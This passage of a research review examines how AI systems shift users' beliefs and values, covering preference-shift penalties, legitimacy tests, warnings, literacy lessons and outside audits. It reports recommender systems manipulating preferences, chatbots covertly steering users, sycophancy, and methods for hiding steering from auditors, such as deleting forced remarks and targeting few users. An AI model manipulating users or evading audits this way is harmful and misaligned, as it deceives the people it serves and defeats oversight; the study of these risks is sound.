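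The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. Judgments on unfamiliar moral dilemmas seem less stable, since ChatGPT's inconsistent advice changed the majority verdict on the footbridge dilemma even though nobody had told it to steer people.

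If developers treat Maria's opinion as delicate, the AI gains nothing by changing it, even by correcting a mistake. It could still answer her questions about buses truthfully if developers reward accuracy separately. But an AI tutor has to change what people believe, so its developers would have to exclude factual beliefs from what they treat as delicate. The tutor could then shift Maria's values by choosing which facts to teach her.

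### Penalties for leaving a baseline

Developers can penalise an AI for causing unusual changes in users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommendation system would change their preferences. They then define "safe shifts" and penalise the system for departing from them.

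They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user would change if the recommendations were random. The system's score combines how much users would value its recommendations according to three sets of preferences:

score = value by current preferences + a × value by initial preferences + b × value by natural preferences

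The weights *a* and *b* determine how much departures from the baselines matter. In the experiments, all three parts counted equally. The table shows the results for simulated users and a system that planned ahead.

| Preferences used to value the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system drove users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Users with these new preferences valued its recommendations highly, but would have disliked them under either set of baseline preferences. The penalty largely prevented this shift. It also reduced the value of recommendations under users' current preferences, a proxy for engagement, by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not.

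The experiment shows that the penalty can work if the baselines are right, but it doesn't establish that they are. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a system that planned ahead would manipulate its users. They also acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless shifts.

Whether a conversation counts as excessive influence can depend on the baseline. Suppose Maria would have stayed at 40 if left alone, reached 48 by reading the local news, or reached 60 after talking to a transport planner. If an AI brings her to 60, she is 20, 12 or 0 points above the baseline, respectively. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also point out that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone is heading toward addiction or violence.

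In practice, the developer would probably choose the baseline, and could make its product look harmless by choosing one close to what the product already does. Even random recommendations would not be a neutral baseline, since they depend on what people have published. A regulator or the users could choose instead, but they would also have to decide which changes are acceptable.

### Judging how a change comes about

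The central claim of Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In these essays, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are good.

In Ammann's example, one person comes to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity, and another because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only the first change seems legitimate. Ammann proposes that the main difference is how much people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

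A third person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody forced the person to watch, but the person did not set out to explore jazz, and the company's commercial interests influenced the selection of videos. Much AI advice is similar in that people choose to ask for it but don't choose which considerations the AI mentions.

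Kanwal and Tran turn several ideas about acceptable change into limits on what an AI may do while trying to improve someone's well-being:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and lasting values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not end up wishing that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
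- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits can conflict. Epistemic integrity permits the AI to correct Maria's mistake, but a bounded influence limit of 10 points per conversation would forbid the correction if it would move her support further than that. An exception for corrections would solve this, but someone would have to decide what counts as an error. Kanwal and Tran restrict epistemic integrity to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is limited.

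Their measure of influence also compares average preferences with and without the AI. If an auditor applied it to a whole group of users, it could miss a sycophantic AI that pushed people in opposite directions.

### Comparing the tests

Accuracy, openness, reversibility and later endorsement are four tests of whether a change came about acceptably. Maria's correction can pass all four, but so can some influence that people would object to.

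| Test | What an evaluator checks | Maria's correction | Influence the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the AI's claims are true | Passes | True facts that favour one side |
| Openness | Whether people know the AI's aim and methods | Passes if the AI says why it is telling her | Persuasion that works even when its aim is obvious |
| Reversibility | Whether people can stop or change back | Passes, although she can't easily unlearn the fact | Changes that people never think to question |
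| Later endorsement | Whether people approve of the change afterwards | Passes if she is glad to know | Changes that also alter people's standards |

The experiments provide evidence for the first two gaps. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when instructed to make only accurate claims, though by much less than when it was allowed to lie. The open conversation about universal basic income changed people's views far more than the covert remarks did. People can refuse or resist open persuasion, but the arguments can still be strong or unfair.

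Sharma and colleagues had to turn such distinctions into instructions for the AI that looked for signs of harm in conversations with Claude. They told it not to count a change as a distortion of someone's values if the person had reflected on Claude's view and felt that the new position was authentically their own. They also exempted cases where Claude helped someone put into words values they already held, or where correcting a factual misunderstanding led naturally to a new moral position. Maria's change would fall under this last exemption. The first exemption, for moral learning, is less reliable, because a person whom an AI has thoroughly misled may also feel that the new view is their own.

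Relying on the person's later endorsement has the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran's version judges the whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end. The AI may have helped form those preferences, so a converted Bob would approve of his own conversion.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose half of all changes are good and people later endorse 90% of those. If they endorse only 30% of the bad changes, then:

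chance that an endorsed change is good = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If the AI also changes people's standards, so that they endorse 85% of the bad changes, the chance that an endorsed change is good falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%. Even sincere endorsement is then almost no evidence that the change was good.

People's endorsement of a changed view means more if they give it after learning how the AI influenced them and what it left out. The Swedish voters in the choice-blindness experiment disowned their altered opinions once they learned of the trick. It also helps if another person or a different AI asks whether they endorse the view. But the developer would have to reveal the AI's instructions so that people could learn how it influenced them, and even an independent interviewer can influence the answer.

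### Warnings and lessons for users

Changing how an AI learns its goals requires access to its training, but anyone can warn its users. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a short notice that developers or others can prompt an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

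The notice cut the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for, in addition to giving them the notice, made no significant difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effects in points instead, the notice reduced the change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Without the notice, people moved an average of 8.4 points, so this is a reduction of about a quarter. The figures probably differ because the two methods weight the topics differently. Some of the reduction could also be a demand effect, since people who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might not want to admit that it changed their minds.

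Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their notice also makes people resist accurate corrections, but a stronger kind of warning had that effect in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In that study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and argued for the view of most academic economists. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

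On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with this one, so the warning reduced the AI's effect by 28%. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who got the warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side rather than checking the claims more carefully. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

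A warning that weakens all persuasion equally helps only if most of the persuasion is misleading. Suppose every conversation moves people's beliefs by *s* points, a share *m* of conversations moves them away from the truth, and the rest move them towards it. If a warning cuts each shift by a fraction *w*, then:

average gain in accuracy = w × s × (2m − 1)

If each conversation shifts people's views by 10 points and a notice cuts that shift by 28%, the notice makes people 1.7 points less accurate on average when one conversation in five is misleading, and 1.7 points more accurate when four in five are. A permanent notice could therefore do more harm than good on a mostly accurate chatbot, but might help on a campaign's chatbot.

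Warnings had no detectable effect on people who used biased writing assistants or sycophantic chatbots. In the experiments where warnings worked, the AI argued against the user, so the user had something to resist. A writing assistant puts its opinion in the user's own text, and a sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees, so people may not notice anything to resist. Labels are even less effective than warnings. They made little difference to the influence of moral advice, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence.

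Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how AI works instead. In an interactive lesson, participants played the part of a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word and choosing which of two answers would earn a higher reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AIs: one that asked for a charity donation, one that tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and one that recommended hotels.

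The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37% of those who took the lesson would be. The estimate is uncertain, and the reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about two-thirds.

Ideally, such a lesson would help people tell good requests from bad ones. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the AI without a cause, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of discernment. But the lesson also reduced the share of people who gave to the charity, and comparing only those who paid can mislead because the lesson affected who agreed to pay. None of the three tasks tested moral judgments or lasting preferences.

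### Balanced answers and withheld verdicts

An AI could also present both sides, or decline to say who is right. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a model could move voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own political position. When the same models talked without steering, the researchers detected no effect, and their estimate ruled out even the smallest effect they had considered important.

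An AI can affect what people think about without arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chatbot acted as a "thinking partner" without naming any values or favouring a side. Participants' priorities still shifted towards personally focused values, by about as much as in experiments designed to change people's values. The shift had receded by the next task, but someone who makes a decision during the conversation may have to live with it after the shift has gone.

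The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Conversations may leave average support for a policy unchanged while drawing people's attention to what they stand to gain or lose.

The AI could correct Maria's mistake by stating as fact that buses are exempt, while presenting both sides on how to weigh cheap driving against clean air. Giving equal weight to the claims that buses will and will not pay would leave her less informed than a plain correction. Correcting facts while balancing values works only when the two can be separated cleanly, and often they can't. For example, deciding whether the charge would affect poorer drivers severely requires both facts about its effects and a value judgment about what counts as severe.

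Withholding a verdict would remove the kind of bare recommendation that shifted people's judgments in the experiments on moral advice. But an AI that only lists considerations still chooses which to include and in what order. In a personal conflict, users may take the lack of a verdict as support, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Someone who needs help deciding whether to leave a relationship may also turn to a less careful adviser.

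Researchers could give people with the same problem an AI that recommends an action, an AI that only sets out the considerations, or no AI. They could then compare the groups' decisions and ask again months later. This would directly test whether declining to give a verdict reduces the AI's influence or only makes it harder to notice.

### Outside audits

An auditor can compare the answers a chatbot gives different people, which most users cannot do. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and watching for more politicised answers. They could then check whether a company keeps its promise not to steer its users.

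In the experiment on universal basic income, the chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. If an auditor held *n* similar conversations, the chance of seeing at least one mention would be:

1 − (1 − 0.034)^n

An auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention after about 90 conversations. One mention would be weak evidence, because an ordinary chatbot sometimes brings up the topic too. The auditor would need more conversations to compare the rates. Auditing becomes much harder if a company steers only some people. If it targeted 2% of users, the share that Williams and colleagues made gameable in their simulation, an auditor posing as random users would need about 4,400 conversations for the same 95% chance.

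A company can also use AI to make its steering harder to detect. To keep their persuasion natural, Velez and colleagues had a second model judge whether each remark about universal basic income fitted the conversation. If a remark in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

Pressure from users may not discourage subtle steering either. Velez and colleagues replayed 437 opening messages to the chatbot with either the covert or the overt instructions. A public reward model, used as a proxy for users' preferences, scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the overt ones. Training on user approval would therefore tend to discourage open campaigning more than occasional slanted remarks.

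Audits of text also cannot measure how much an AI changes its users, because a biased answer may persuade nobody and one that looks balanced may still shift people's priorities. Measuring that would require a randomised experiment on real users. Companies can already run one, but outside researchers would need their cooperation or, like Velez and colleagues, a chatbot service of their own.
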